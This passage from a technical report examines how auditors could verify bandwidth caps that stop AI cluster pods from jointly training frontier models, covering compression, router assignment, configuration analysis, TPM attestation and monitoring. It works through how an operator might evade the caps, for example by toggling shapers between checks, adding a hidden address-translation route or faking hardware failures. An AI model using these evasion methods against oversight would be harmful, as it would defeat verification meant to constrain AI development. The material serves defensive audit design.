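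Activation compression is a larger uncertainty. Lucid Computing allows for a factor of four and treats eight as speculative, but researchers have reported much more on small models. *Subspace Networks* (Pluralis Research, 2025) reports hundredfold compression, and *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) reports 128-fold compression on a two-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens. The *ResBM* model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 21.77, against 21.75 without compression. This comparison favors the compressed model, because only that model used Muon, an optimizer that the paper finds trains faster. In a separate test with slower GPUs, compression let the model train at full speed over links of 80 Mb/s, a twelfth of Lucid Computing's cap.

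*Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) found that the Pluralis method lost a good deal of accuracy under heavy compression. The paper's own method performed close to ordinary training at sixteenfold compression, but on a model of only 150 million parameters. Errors in compressed activations pass from one slice of the model to the next and can build up, so none of these results shows what would happen at 60 trillion parameters. The table gives the slowdown if they did hold at that size, with Lucid Computing's other inputs unchanged.

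| Activation compression | Auditor assigns pods to routers at random | Operator chooses the pods behind each router |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1,500 | About 95 |
| 4-fold | About 370 | About 25 |
| 16-fold | About 95 | About 6 |
| 128-fold | About 12 | None |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because the calculation leaves out the exchanges between copies of the 60-trillion-parameter model. Lucid Computing's appendix puts these at about 2 MB per token and calls them negligible, although by its own formula the pipeline moves only 1 to 2.3 MB per token. The omission favors the operator, so the floor still holds, but an operator who compressed the activations heavily would have to compress these exchanges too.

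The right-hand column describes what Lucid Computing considers the most important remaining risk. An operator who decides which pods sit behind which router can fill one router's group with pods that hold the same slice of the model. Every random delivery then reaches a suitable pod, and only the bandwidth cap slows the training. Lucid Computing puts the resulting slowdown at 90 to 220 without compression and as little as 25 with it. At 25, the fleet of 10,000 racks would finish training in a little over three months.

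The company therefore recommends that the auditor control the assignment and reshuffle it periodically. After each reshuffle, the operator would have to move 14 to 30 TB of data into each pod to restore the grouping, which takes 30 to 70 hours at the capped rate. Losing 70 hours a week would raise a 25-fold slowdown only to about 40-fold, although Lucid Computing suggests that even a weekly reshuffle would be burdensome. A daily reshuffle would work much better, because the operator could not finish moving the data before the next one.

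The random router may have another weakness. The model assumes that the operator must send a whole payload before learning whether it reached the right pod. If the router forwarded data as it arrived, the operator could send a few bytes, have the pod report which slice it held, and stop if it was the wrong one. Misses would then add almost no delay, and the slowdown would fall to the values in the right-hand column even with random assignment. To prevent this, the router would have to receive each request in full before choosing a pod.

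### Limiting each direction separately

Lucid Computing uses the same cap in both directions, although by its own figures pods need to send much less than they receive. The outgoing cap could be 20 MB/s, twice the heaviest legitimate outgoing load, without interfering with serving. In pipeline training, each pod has to send about as much as it receives, so this cap would raise the slowdown from a factor of 25 to about 150, even if the operator chose the pods behind each router. For pods that return only text, an outgoing cap of 4 MB/s would raise the slowdown to more than 700.

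An outgoing limit is also easier to enforce than an incoming one, since it needs only a shaper at the pod's edge or the transmit settings on its DPUs. It restricts reinforcement learning less, because most pods doing that work mainly need to receive new weights.

### Why the two caps differ a thousandfold

Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s per pod is a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s. Both caps are based on the traffic a busy pod needs to receive its users' requests, so the difference comes from their assumptions about serving.

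| | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per second | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
| Bytes per token | 2.1 | 133 | 63 |
| Cap relative to the heaviest load | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Cap per pod | 125 KB/s | 125 MB/s | 1,000 |

Faster chips account for a factor of 11, which an auditor can do little about. Most of the gap comes from bytes per token, which the two sides can influence. Scher and Thiergart count only the 17 bits that identify a token, while Lucid Computing allows for images and ordinary web formatting. If its pods read only text and received it as bare token numbers, a cap of 2 MB/s would leave the same headroom and make the estimated slowdowns about 60 times greater. Confining images to a few pods, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would let the rest run under the lower cap.

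Scher and Thiergart want to prevent pods from jointly training a model small enough to fit in a single pod, whereas Lucid Computing explicitly excludes such models from its proposal. At Lucid's figure of eight bytes per parameter, a pod has room to train a model of up to 3.8 trillion parameters, and pods could share the work using DiLoCo. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gb/s network, the same rate as the cap, with little loss of quality. An agreement that forbids training at today's frontier, and not just well beyond it, would need a much lower limit.

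### Loading models through a slow uplink

*FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports load times for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model whose files take up 805 GB. Standard software took from 45 seconds to about two minutes to load it on one four-GPU tray of a GB300 rack. At 125 KB/s, the same files would take 75 days to enter a pod, as would those of Llama 3.1 405B, which are almost the same size. At 125 MB/s, the 6 TB model in Lucid Computing's example would take about 13 hours.

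Operators load models more often than new versions come out. Zhu and colleagues list cases in which a service adds copies to meet demand, brings back a model it had removed to free up chips, or replaces a failed server. Many of these reloads don't need the uplink. The software Zhu and colleagues built copies a loaded model from one tray to eight others over NVLink in about a third of a second, so a pod can recover from a failed tray if another tray holds the same model.

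Lucid Computing's example pod is less resilient. The design limits its fast storage to 4 TB, which is too little for the model's 6 TB of weights. After a power cut, the pod would have to reload the model over the uplink and would be out of service for 13 hours. The weights would also need a separate route into the pod, because the pods accept only inference requests and the router sends those to random pods.

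Scher and Thiergart propose scheduled windows, about once every 48 hours, in which the uplink runs at full speed. Loading Llama once every 48 hours would average 4.7 MB/s, or 37 times the 125 KB/s cap. The windows would be awkward for DiLoCo, because a pod would run about 28,000 training steps between exchanges, while the tests mentioned earlier used at most 500. The auditor would have to confirm that each window opened on schedule, closed on time and carried no more than the declared amount. Loading needs only incoming traffic, so the outgoing limit can stay in force throughout.

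Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest looking at total traffic over a longer period, which amounts to a volume budget. The operator could load a model at any time if it stayed within, say, 810 GB a week. The auditor would only need to count bytes, but such a budget is easier to abuse than a window. If the budget covered both directions, the operator could use it for 100 compressed DiLoCo exchanges of 8.1 GB each. With 500 steps between exchanges, that would allow 86 hours of training a week, about half the normal speed.

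Restricting the budget to incoming data would prevent this, because DiLoCo pods also have to send updates. It would not prevent reinforcement learning, because 810 GB would cover 26 weight updates of 31 GB each, the size Hu and colleagues measured on a 671-billion-parameter model. A 125 KB/s uplink carries fewer than three such updates a week. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention an exception for infrequent bursts. A limit of one large transfer a week would still allow a full load but not a stream of small updates. The auditor would have to count transfers as well as bytes.

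Their most demanding option is a loading server that the auditor trusts. The operator would copy the weights to this server, which would check that the model was allowed and then send it into the pod at high speed. If the auditor had already approved the model, the server could compare its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with the one on record. The operator could then reload the model after a fault without anyone examining the weights. A new model would be harder to check because it could be the latest version from a forbidden training run. Ruling that out probably means inspecting the weights or the training records, and bandwidth limits are meant to avoid such inspections. The auditor would also have to ensure that no other machine could use the fast path. A dedicated cable from the loading server would be safer than a rule that recognizes its network address, since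 another machine could forge the address.

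## How an auditor reads the configuration

Port speed caps, access lists and shapers are all entries in a device's configuration, so an auditor can check them by reading it. But each device keeps several records of its settings, which can differ for innocent reasons, so the auditor has to pick the right one. The auditor then has to combine the records from all the devices, because no single device shows whether two pods are separate.

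### The kinds of record

*Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)* (Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues, 2018), an IETF standard also known as RFC 8342, defines these records. A switch loads its startup configuration into the running configuration, which may contain templates, as well as entries that an administrator has marked inactive. The switch expands the templates and leaves out the inactive entries to get the intended configuration, which it then tries to apply. The operational state shows the values in use, along with readings such as traffic counters.

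Many large clusters also have a central controller, which keeps its own database of what each device should be doing.

| Record | What it holds | How it can mislead an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's database | Settings the controller means each device to have | Someone may have changed the device by hand |
| Startup configuration | Settings for the next boot | It may omit recent changes |
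| Running configuration | Current settings, including inactive entries | An inactive shaper can look like a working one |
| Intended configuration | Settings the device tries to apply | Some may not have taken effect |
| Operational state | Values in use now | It may be different after a reboot |

The operational state matters most because it includes settings that appear in none of the device's other records. Another system can give a running switch "dynamic" settings that disappear at the next reboot. A switch also learns some values from its neighbors, such as a negotiated port speed. The standard calls for devices to label each value with its origin. If a port runs at 1 Gb/s, the label "intended" means the speed comes from the port's configuration, while "learned" means it came from negotiation and the port may have no cap. The label isn't conclusive, because a device may also use "learned"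 when the negotiated speed happens to equal a configured one.

An auditor should still read the intended configuration, because it can contain settings for hardware that isn't installed. If an operator configures a 400 Gb/s uplink but leaves out the module the port needs, the uplink doesn't appear in the operational state. Once someone inserts the module, the switch will try to apply the settings.

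### Retrieving the records

It is better for an auditor to query the devices directly than to ask the operator to email the files. Two common protocols for this are NETCONF, an IETF standard, and gNMI, from OpenConfig, a project of large network operators. *NETCONF Extensions to Support the Network Management Datastore Architecture* (Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues, 2019) added a "get-data" operation, which lets the auditor name the record to read. gNMI has a "Get" operation that can request either configuration or state, and a "Set" operation that changes settings.

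The auditor needs an account that can read the whole configuration but not change it. This protects the operator from mistakes and the auditor from blame if the network fails. With gNMI, the operator would allow the account to use "Get" but not "Set". NETCONF access rules can hide individual settings from an account, and the device leaves those settings out of its reply without giving an error. The auditor should therefore ask to see the access rules, or watch an administrator run the same query from an account with full access and compare the two replies.

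Not every device supports these protocols, and those that do aren't required to offer every record. A device may also omit settings from its operational state if it can't report them accurately, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a setting is absent. The auditor would have to use the vendor's management software to read InfiniBand and NVLink partitions.

### From thousands of files to one answer

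Nobody could check a large network by reading its files one at a time. The largest network that Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* had 2,735 devices and about 8.7 million lines of configuration. Batfish, the open-source program they describe, takes in the device files, a map of the links, and any routes that outside networks announce. It works in four steps:

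1. It translates each vendor's configuration language into a common format.
2. It simulates the devices exchanging routes until nothing changes, which gives a predicted forwarding table for every device.
3. It starts with the set of all packets that could leave a given point and follows them through the network. At each device, it keeps only the packets that the forwarding table and access lists would let through.
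4. If a packet breaks the auditor's rule, it returns that packet as an example, with the table entries and access rules the packet matched along the way.

The auditor's main question is whether any packet can get from pod A to pod B without passing through the shaper. Batfish has a type of query for this, which engineers normally use to confirm that all traffic from the internet passes through a firewall. Batfish adds one bit to its description of each packet and sets the bit when the packet crosses the chosen device. If a packet can reach pod B with the bit unset, there is a way around the shaper.

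A second method starts from the forwarding tables that the switches are using, so it doesn't have to predict them. In *Header Space Analysis* (2012), Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown treat a packet's header as a string of *L* bits and each device as a function. The function takes a header and the port where it arrived, and gives the header and port with which it leaves:

T(h, p) → {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …}

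A device's function returns an empty set if the device drops the packet. An *x* stands for a bit that can be either 0 or 1, so one expression can cover many headers. For example, if a router sends eight-bit headers matching 1001xxxx to a firewall that passes only headers ending in 10, 1001xx10 remains. The software applies the functions in order along every path from pod A to pod B. If every path ends with no headers left, no packet can get through. Working with groups of headers takes time roughly in proportion to *dR*², where *d* is the largest number of devices on a path and *R* is the largest number of rules in a device. Testing all 2ᴸ headers of *L* bits separately would be impossible.

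The functions can also change a header. A later device in the same example rewrites 10011x10 as 01011x10, as routers do when they translate addresses. Kazemian and colleagues show that traffic can leak between two parts of a network this way, even if their address ranges don't overlap.

An auditor would want to use both methods. If the tables Batfish predicts from the files differ from those the switches report, something other than the files may have set the switches' tables. Batfish can also predict what would happen if a link failed or the operator added a route.

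Neither method checks the rate limit. Kazemian and colleagues leave bandwidth out of their model, and a Batfish query can confirm that packets cross the shaper but not that the shaper is set to 1 MB/s, so the auditor has to read that number separately. Both methods also need a complete list of devices and cables, and neither follows data through a server that receives it and resends it in new packets. Batfish's packet sets describe IPv4 headers, so the auditor needs another way to rule out IPv6. None of the eleven networks in the Batfish tests used InfiniBand.

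### Results at large operators

Batfish is fast enough for this job. Running on an Apple laptop, it could read the files for the network of 2,735 devices, compute the forwarding tables and answer 100 queries in about five minutes. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the 2015 paper that introduced Batfish, reports that it found many violations in two university networks and that the operators confirmed most of them as errors.

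Some cloud companies have built similar tools for their own networks. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes two at Microsoft's Azure: one for access lists, in use since 2013, and a newer one for forwarding tables. The newer tool breaks a network-wide rule into smaller rules that it checks on each device separately, so it doesn't need a snapshot of every device at the same moment. In a cluster of pods, one of these smaller rules might be that a pod's switch has no route to another pod except through the gateway. Slides by Tantsura (2022) describe the same approach running on more than 100,000 devices.

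Alibaba uses a tool to check the configurations of the more than 2,000 routers that connect its data centers. In *New Evolution of Hoyan* (2025), Yuan, Ye and colleagues report that it helped cut the share of network incidents caused by configuration errors from 56 percent to 5 percent. About 16 percent of the risks the tool caught in 2024 were old errors that would have had no effect until someone changed another device. The tool also audits the live configurations every day and has found tens of high-risk problems.

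Google's experience was much worse. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, tried 1,500 of the company's production configurations in Batfish, and all failed at the first step because they used features Batfish doesn't support. In a test with three routers in a row, Batfish reported that the middle router could not reach the first, although the vendor's software forwarded the packets. Batfish had ignored an address because it couldn't handle the order of the lines in the file. This kind of error would be dangerous in an audit because the tool would report that two pods were separate when they weren't.

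Krentsel and colleagues propose replacing the simulation with the vendor's real switch software, running on ordinary computers. They load the operator's configuration files into it, wait for the routes to settle, read the forwarding tables over gNMI and pass them to Batfish for the last two steps. They ran up to 1,000 emulated devices on 17 machines. A copy of a 30-router part of Google's network took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three minutes to settle. An auditor could do the same without relying on Batfish to interpret the configuration files, but would need the vendors' cooperation to get the switch software.

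### A small audit, worked through

Suppose an operator has two GB300 racks, pod A and pod B. Inside each rack, a switch connects the trays' front-end and management ports. Each rack switch has a cable to a shared gateway and a 1 Gb/s cable to a management router, which connects to two administration servers. The gateway has a single uplink to the rest of the data center, limited to 1 MB/s in each direction for both pods combined. The two sides have agreed not to limit the management cables, because the pods may use them only to reach the administration servers.

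The auditor starts with an inventory. The racks have 36 trays, each with a DPU, and 144 compute-fabric ports. The network has two rack switches, a gateway and a router. An inspector counts the equipment, traces the cables and compares the serial numbers on the labels with those the devices report. Many switches can also identify the device at the other end of each cable, which gives the auditor a second map to compare with the operator's. The auditor then writes down the expected settings.

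| Equipment | Expected setting | What the auditor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-fabric ports | All 144 shut | Operational state and saved settings of each card |
| Rack switches | All outside traffic goes to the gateway, except traffic to and from the administration servers | Forwarding tables and access lists |
| Gateway | Traffic leaves the pods only by the uplink, at 1 MB/s with a 1 MB burst; the same limit applies to incoming traffic | Forwarding table, shaper and policer |
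| Management router | Each pod can reach the administration servers but not the other pod | Forwarding table, access list and address-translation rules |

Addresses in pod A begin with 10.1, those in pod B with 10.2, and those on the management network with 10.9. On the management cables, the rack switches accept only packets to or from addresses beginning with 10.9. The management router drops any packet that arrives from one pod and is addressed to the other.

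The planted error is a translation rule on the management router, which a technician added while repairing a tray in pod B. When a packet arrives for 10.9.0.50, the router changes the destination to the tray's address, 10.2.0.5, and the source to its own address, 10.9.0.1. The rule looks like an ordinary way for an administration server to reach the tray. Both rack switches match the expected settings.

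But a tray in pod A can also send packets to 10.9.0.50. Its rack switch permits them because the address begins with 10.9. The router applies its access list while the packets are still addressed to 10.9.0.50, then changes the destination to pod B and forwards them. Pod B's rack switch accepts them because they now come from 10.9.0.1, and replies return the same way. This gives the two pods a 125 MB/s connection that bypasses the shaper and is 125 times as fast as the agreed limit. The same lines might be harmless on another vendor's router because, as Brown and colleagues note, vendors filter and translate packets in different orders.

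The auditor runs three queries:

- Can a packet that starts in either pod end in the other without crossing the uplink?
- Can a packet from either pod reach anything else, apart from the administration servers, without crossing the uplink?
- Can the administration servers reach every tray?

The first query finds the error and returns a packet from pod A to 10.9.0.50, with the rules that let it through. A search limited to packets addressed to pod B would find nothing, because these packets start out with a management address as their destination. By default, Batfish checks only the source addresses that a machine would normally use, to spare engineers irrelevant warnings. An auditor should turn this restriction off, since an operator trying to evade the limit could forge source addresses.

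The answer to the third query should be yes. If it is no, the software has probably misread the files, as it did in Google's test, and the auditor can't trust a "no" to the other two queries.

The last step is to compare the settings with the traffic counters. In a day, the uplink can carry at most:

1 MB + 86,400 s × 1 MB/s ≈ 86.4 GB in each direction

Suppose the gateway counted 60 GB leaving by the uplink, of which 38 GB came from pod A and 22 GB from pod B. These figures agree with one another and with the limit. On the management side, though, pod A sent 2 TB and pod B received 2 TB, while the administration servers handled only 5 GB. Nearly all of the 2 TB must have gone from pod A to pod B. If nobody had used the translation rule yet, the counters would have looked normal and only the query would have revealed the error.

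The comparison has to be fairly precise. Alibaba's engineers investigate a link when its measured traffic differs from the prediction by more than, for example, 10 percent of the link's capacity. On a 1 Gb/s management cable, that threshold is 12.5 MB/s, more than twelve times the limit on the uplink. A mismatch also doesn't prove cheating. When Yuan and colleagues traced the causes of inaccurate predictions over about six months, 54 percent of the problems were in the monitoring data, including missing routes, outdated network maps and wrong traffic volumes.

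The operator can fix this error by deleting the rule. The auditor should also ask for a policer on each management cable, which would limit the damage from similar mistakes.

### The payment-card precedent

Companies that handle payment cards already have to prove that their networks are properly divided. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies impose by contract, applies to the systems that hold card data and everything connected to them. A company can keep the rest of its network outside most of the rules by segmenting it from those systems, but it must then have a tester try to break through the divisions at least once every 12 months and after any change to them. Service providers, which handle card data for other businesses, must have this test done at least every six months. Companies must also review the configuration of their firewalls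 and similar controls at least every six months.

Combining reading and testing would suit AI clusters too. In the worked example, the auditor could send 1 GB from pod A to pod B by the permitted route, which should take about 17 minutes at 1 MB/s. This would test the rate limit, which the reachability software can't check. The auditor could then try to send data over the management network and the other paths that should be closed.

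These intervals are much too long for an AI cluster, however. They suit a company that wants its divisions to work and mainly needs to catch mistakes. If every pod in a large cluster had an unlimited 1 Gb/s connection, an operator could train Llama 3.1 405B with low-communication methods in about 70 days, by the earlier estimate, and restore the settings before the next six-monthly test. Testing after every change is a better rule, but a controller that moves GPUs between customers may change the divisions many times a day.

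The card rules also let a company's own staff do the tests if they are qualified and independent of the people who run the network. That would be a weak safeguard if the company or its government wanted to cheat.

### What a configuration reveals

Operators have good reasons not to hand over their configurations. A full set shows the cluster's size and how its parts connect. It may also contain scrambled passwords, encryption keys, customers' names and the addresses of administrators' machines. An attacker can use the software versions to work out which known flaws to try, and the access lists to find open paths. Even the researchers who build these tools face restrictions. Brown and colleagues ran some tests on a particular laptop because they weren't allowed to copy certain networks' data to another machine, and Kazemian and colleagues withheld the exact addresses and ports in Stanford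 University's network.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes confidentiality a basic requirement of verification and warns that careless verification could expose sensitive information. Its main concern is the theft of models, data and code. A switch configuration contains none of these, but it could help someone steal them.

One solution is redaction. The operator can delete passwords and keys, because the auditor's queries don't need them. Addresses and names are harder to redact, because the software has to match references to the same thing across files. The operator would have to replace each name with its own code, used consistently across the files, and change the addresses while keeping ranges intact. If a rule covers a block of 256 addresses, it must still cover the same machines after the change. Netconan, an open-source program, makes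 replacements of this kind.

The operator could also remove a line that matters, such as the translation rule in the example. To guard against this, the operator could give the auditor a cryptographic hash of every original file before redacting anything. The auditor would then choose a few files at random, go on site to check that the originals match their hashes, and inspect them. This would catch widespread tampering but could easily miss one altered file among thousands.

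Running the auditor's software on site would probably be better. The inspectors would bring a computer, connect it to the management network through the read-only account, run the queries and leave the computer behind, taking only the answers with them. The Batfish results suggest that a laptop would be enough for a network of a few thousand devices. The operator would want to examine the software first to check that it didn't leak anything, which is easier with an open-source program. If a query found a violation, the example packet would reveal some addresses and rules, so the two sides might agree to discuss the violation on site and record only the outcome.

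On-site analysis keeps the data private, but its results are reliable only if the files and replies from the operator's devices are accurate. These can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. Krentsel and colleagues describe a router whose forwarding chip was missing entries because of a hardware fault. A dishonest operator with full control of a switch could also make it return a false forwarding table, and the software, though working correctly, would then conclude that the pods were separate when they were connected. The physical inventory and the test transfers give some protection against this, as would the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose, which would observe the traffic independently.

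## Checking continuously that nothing has changed

An auditor who reads every setting in a cluster learns only what the settings were at that moment. Suppose a shaper limits a pod's 400 Gb/s uplink port to 1 MB/s, and the operator wants to train Llama 3.1 405B with DiLoCo, exchanging uncompressed updates every 500 steps. At the port's full speed, each exchange takes about 16 seconds. If the operator turns the shaper off for half a minute every 52 minutes, the 70-day run can proceed almost as if there were no limit. The shaper is off for about 16 hours in total, or 1 percent of the time, so an auditor who reads the setting once, at a random moment, has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

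### Ways to notice a change

Switches can notify the auditor whenever someone changes a setting. Over NETCONF, the notice can include who made the change and which part of the configuration it affected. But if the connection to the auditor fails, or an administrator turns these notices off, the auditor receives none, just as when nothing has changed. Devices should therefore also send a numbered message at regular intervals, so that a missing message is a reason to investigate.

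The auditor keeps an approved copy of each device's settings, called a baseline, and periodically compares it with what the device reports, to catch changes whose notices were lost. WECC, which oversees the reliability of the power grid in western North America, lists keeping an accurate baseline first among the control objectives it suggests in *CIP-010-4 Controls Guidance and Compliance Failure Points*. For an AI cluster, the comparison has to include the operational state as well as the saved files. If an administrator lifts a cap and restores it between comparisons, the auditor won't see the change.

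Traffic counters are better than configuration checks at catching a temporary change. If an operator changes a setting and later restores it, the running total still includes the bytes that crossed the uplink in the meantime.

The auditor also needs a history that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Each log entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later hash. The operator could still do that, so the device should send its latest hash to the auditor immediately. A rewritten log would then no longer match the hashes the auditor holds. The traffic taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose also send each hash to the auditor as the data passes, and both sides record the time of arrival.

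The operator would also have to store the traffic itself in case the auditor asked for it. A year of traffic from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take up about 1,260 petabytes, by a deliberately high estimate. The hard drives would cost an estimated €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. A log of settings would take up far less space. If 10,000 devices each sent one 32-byte hash an hour, the auditor would have to store 2.8 GB a year.

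Short log entries need extra protection if the operator wants to keep them private. Cankaya and colleagues warn that an auditor could guess the text behind a hash by trying every likely possibility, and they estimate that one specialized chip could do this within a month for any meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens. An entry that records a port speed has only a few possible values, so an auditor could guess it almost instantly. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

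A log of this kind shows that nobody altered the entries afterward, but not that the device recorded every change in the first place.

### The prototype's monitor

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor is a simple form of continuous checking that measures traffic but not settings. A program on each server tracks the bytes and packets that travel between servers, the bytes that travel between chips inside the server, and the running total of bytes sent to other servers. It passes these readings to Prometheus, a widely used open-source database for measurements over time. A separate program compares the readings with the thresholds and sends an alert if they are too high.

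The database takes a sample every 15 seconds, and the graphs show averages over five minutes, or about 20 samples. Training sends data in spikes that last only milliseconds, so even ordinary training appears on the graphs as a flat line. Sarbakysh and Moskvin considered a monitor with millisecond precision but judged that it would be a separate project and could make the system much more expensive to adopt.

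Bursts between samples can evade the 1 MB/s alert, but not the alert at 2 GB in an hour. On the prototype's 12.5 GB/s link, a 3 GB burst lasts about a quarter of a second. A monitor that reads the momentary rate every 15 seconds has a 1.6 percent chance of detecting a burst sent at a random time, and no chance if the operator knows when the samples are due and avoids them. The hourly alert uses a running total, to which the network card adds every byte. If that total rises from 500 GB to 503 GB between samples, the alert goes off.

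A monitor that calculates average rates from the running total also catches large bursts. A 3 GB burst averages 10 MB/s over five minutes, ten times the first threshold. A 200 MB burst averages 0.67 MB/s, which is below that threshold, but ten of them in an hour add up to 2 GB.

The hourly alert is stricter than the 1 MB/s limit. A pod sending a steady 1 MB/s would reach 2 GB after 33 minutes, so the alert limits the average rate over an hour to about 560 KB/s. A server that generated images for a whole hour at the peak rate in the prototype's tests would trigger the alert without exceeding 1 MB/s. An auditor who enforces a hard limit of 1 MB/s should therefore raise the hourly threshold to at least 3.6 GB.

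All of this depends on an accurate byte count. A restart usually resets the count to zero, and any bytes that passed after the last sample are lost. Older 32-bit counters return to zero after 4.3 GB, which takes a third of a second at 12.5 GB/s, while a 64-bit counter would last 47 years at that speed. More seriously, an administrator could feed the program false numbers.

In the weakest version that Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe, the auditor trusts that the operator's figures are complete and accurate. In a stronger version, a security chip provides cryptographic evidence.

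### How a switch proves what software it started

The evidence comes from a procedure called remote attestation. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, set out how it works for switches, routers and firewalls. Their document, also known as RFC 9683, assumes that each device contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with its own secret keys. The procedure has five steps:

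1. When the switch starts, a small piece of trusted code computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on from the built-in firmware to the operating system. Engineers call each hash a measurement.
2. The switch adds each measurement to a register in the TPM and writes an entry in an ordinary log. Software can't set the register to a value of its choice.
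3. The auditor sends the switch a challenge that contains a random number, called a nonce.
4. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip. The switch returns this signed reply, called a quote, along with the log.
5. The auditor checks the signature and the nonce, confirms that the log agrees with the registers, and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes the software's supplier has published for genuine versions.

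In the second step, the TPM combines each measurement with what the register already holds:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. If malicious software deleted or changed a log entry, the value the auditor recalculates from the log would not match the register. The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old quote. A certificate from the manufacturer links the key to the device's serial number, so the operator can't pass off one switch's quote as another's without moving the chip.

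A valid quote is good evidence that a particular switch started with genuine software. This makes the switch's other reports more credible, because genuine software normally reports port speeds and forwarding tables correctly. The quote doesn't show that the software is free of security flaws, and it usually doesn't cover the settings that limit a pod.

Attestation can cover some configuration. By convention, TPMs use even-numbered registers for programs and odd-numbered ones for their data and settings. These are mostly settings that affect how the device starts. An administrator who turns off a shaper an hour after start-up doesn't change any program or setting that the switch measured as it started. Many switches run Linux, which can also measure each program launched later, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous attestation of a running system for future work.

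A new challenge doesn't prove that a switch's configuration is unchanged. RFC 9334, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, points out that a device may have generated the values in a quote long before it signed them. According to the IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a nonce forces the device to make a new signature but not new measurements. If a switch starts on Monday, an administrator lifts the cap on Tuesday and the auditor sends a challenge on Wednesday, the switch can return a valid quote with Monday's measurements. Even freshly collected values could be out of date a moment later.

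Vendors could narrow this gap by having the switch measure its configuration after every change and record the result in the TPM. The operator could remove that record only by restarting the switch, and the restart would show in the count that a current TPM includes in its quote. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest giving rare, important events such as configuration changes their own register, separate from routine measurements. The auditor could then check a short log of changes instead of thousands of mixed entries. The switch's running software would still have to report each change to the TPM faithfully.

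Fedorkow and colleagues also assume that the device's owner wants to know the truth, but here the owner is the party under suspicion. Their procedure lets owners install their own keys and choose the reference values. It also relies on owners to protect the device physically, because a thief could move a TPM into a counterfeit device. An auditor should accept only keys that the manufacturer installed and should get the reference values directly from it. Inspectors would need to seal or check the switches. The auditor should also insist on TPM 2.0, because the older version uses SHA-1, a hash function that researchers have broken. Attestation is much less useful if the auditor's government distrusts the manufacturer.

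### The odds of escaping

An auditor doesn't have to catch every violation, because a training run needs many of them. If each violation has a 1 percent chance of being caught, and the checks are independent, the chance that 500 violations all escape is:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7 percent

In the example at the start, each violation lasts 30 seconds. An auditor who reads the setting at random moments, on average every 50 minutes, has a 1 percent chance of catching each one. The operator needs 500 exchanges in the first 18 days. The chance that the auditor has caught none of them falls to one half after 69 exchanges, or about two and a half days.

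The whole run needs about 1,950 exchanges, and each of its roughly 120 pods must open its uplink for every exchange, so the auditor can read different pods at different times. The table gives the chance that the whole run escapes detection.

| Average time between readings of an uplink | Auditor reads one pod's uplink | Auditor reads all 120 uplinks, each at its own random times |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | Practically none | Practically none |
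| 1 day | 51% | Practically none |
| 1 week | 91% | Less than 0.001% |
| 35 days | 98% | About 10% |

Readings don't need to be frequent, then, if they are random, spread over many devices and not falsified. The operator can improve its chances of avoiding detection by shortening each violation. With hundredfold compression, an exchange takes a fraction of a second at full port speed, and a script might turn the shaper off for only two seconds. Readings every 35 days would then miss the run about 86 percent of the time, even with all 120 pods included. A true byte count would still easily reveal the run, since each compressed exchange moves 8.1 GB, four times the prototype's hourly threshold.

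The calculation fails if the operator can predict the checks. An operator who knows that the auditor reads the settings on the hour can lift the cap at a quarter past, restore it before the next reading, and never be caught, however many exchanges the run needs. The auditor should choose check times secretly and at random.

It also fails if one trick can defeat all the checks at once. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the operator has found a way to make every switch report the approved settings, whatever the real ones are. The chance that 500 violations go undetected is then about 5.6 percent instead of 0.7 percent, and no number of extra readings can bring it below 5 percent. Independent evidence helps more than additional readings of the same kind. For example, the auditor could compare a switch's byte count with one from a device that the operator doesn't control.

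Baker and colleagues argue that a rational violator will take the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest part of the whole system. If the auditor checks the uplinks every hour but the management network only once a year, the operator's chance of being caught depends on the yearly check.

### Legitimate changes and false alarms

Large clusters change for many innocent reasons, including frequent hardware repairs. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's Llama 3 training, in which 16,384 GPUs had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day, and the largest GB300 cluster in NVIDIA's design would have about 35. Many failures don't require any change to the network, but when a technician replaces a tray or a cable, ports close and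 reopen, and serial numbers may change. Planned work causes further changes, especially if the operator's controller moves GPUs between customers several times a day.

An auditor who received an alert for each of these events would soon start dismissing them, and the operator could hide a violation among them. Cankaya and colleagues worry that an operator could similarly fake hardware failures to send hidden signals out of the data center. They suggest screening for suspicious failure rates, which would help here too, since it should flag a pod whose uplink reportedly needs repair every 52 minutes.

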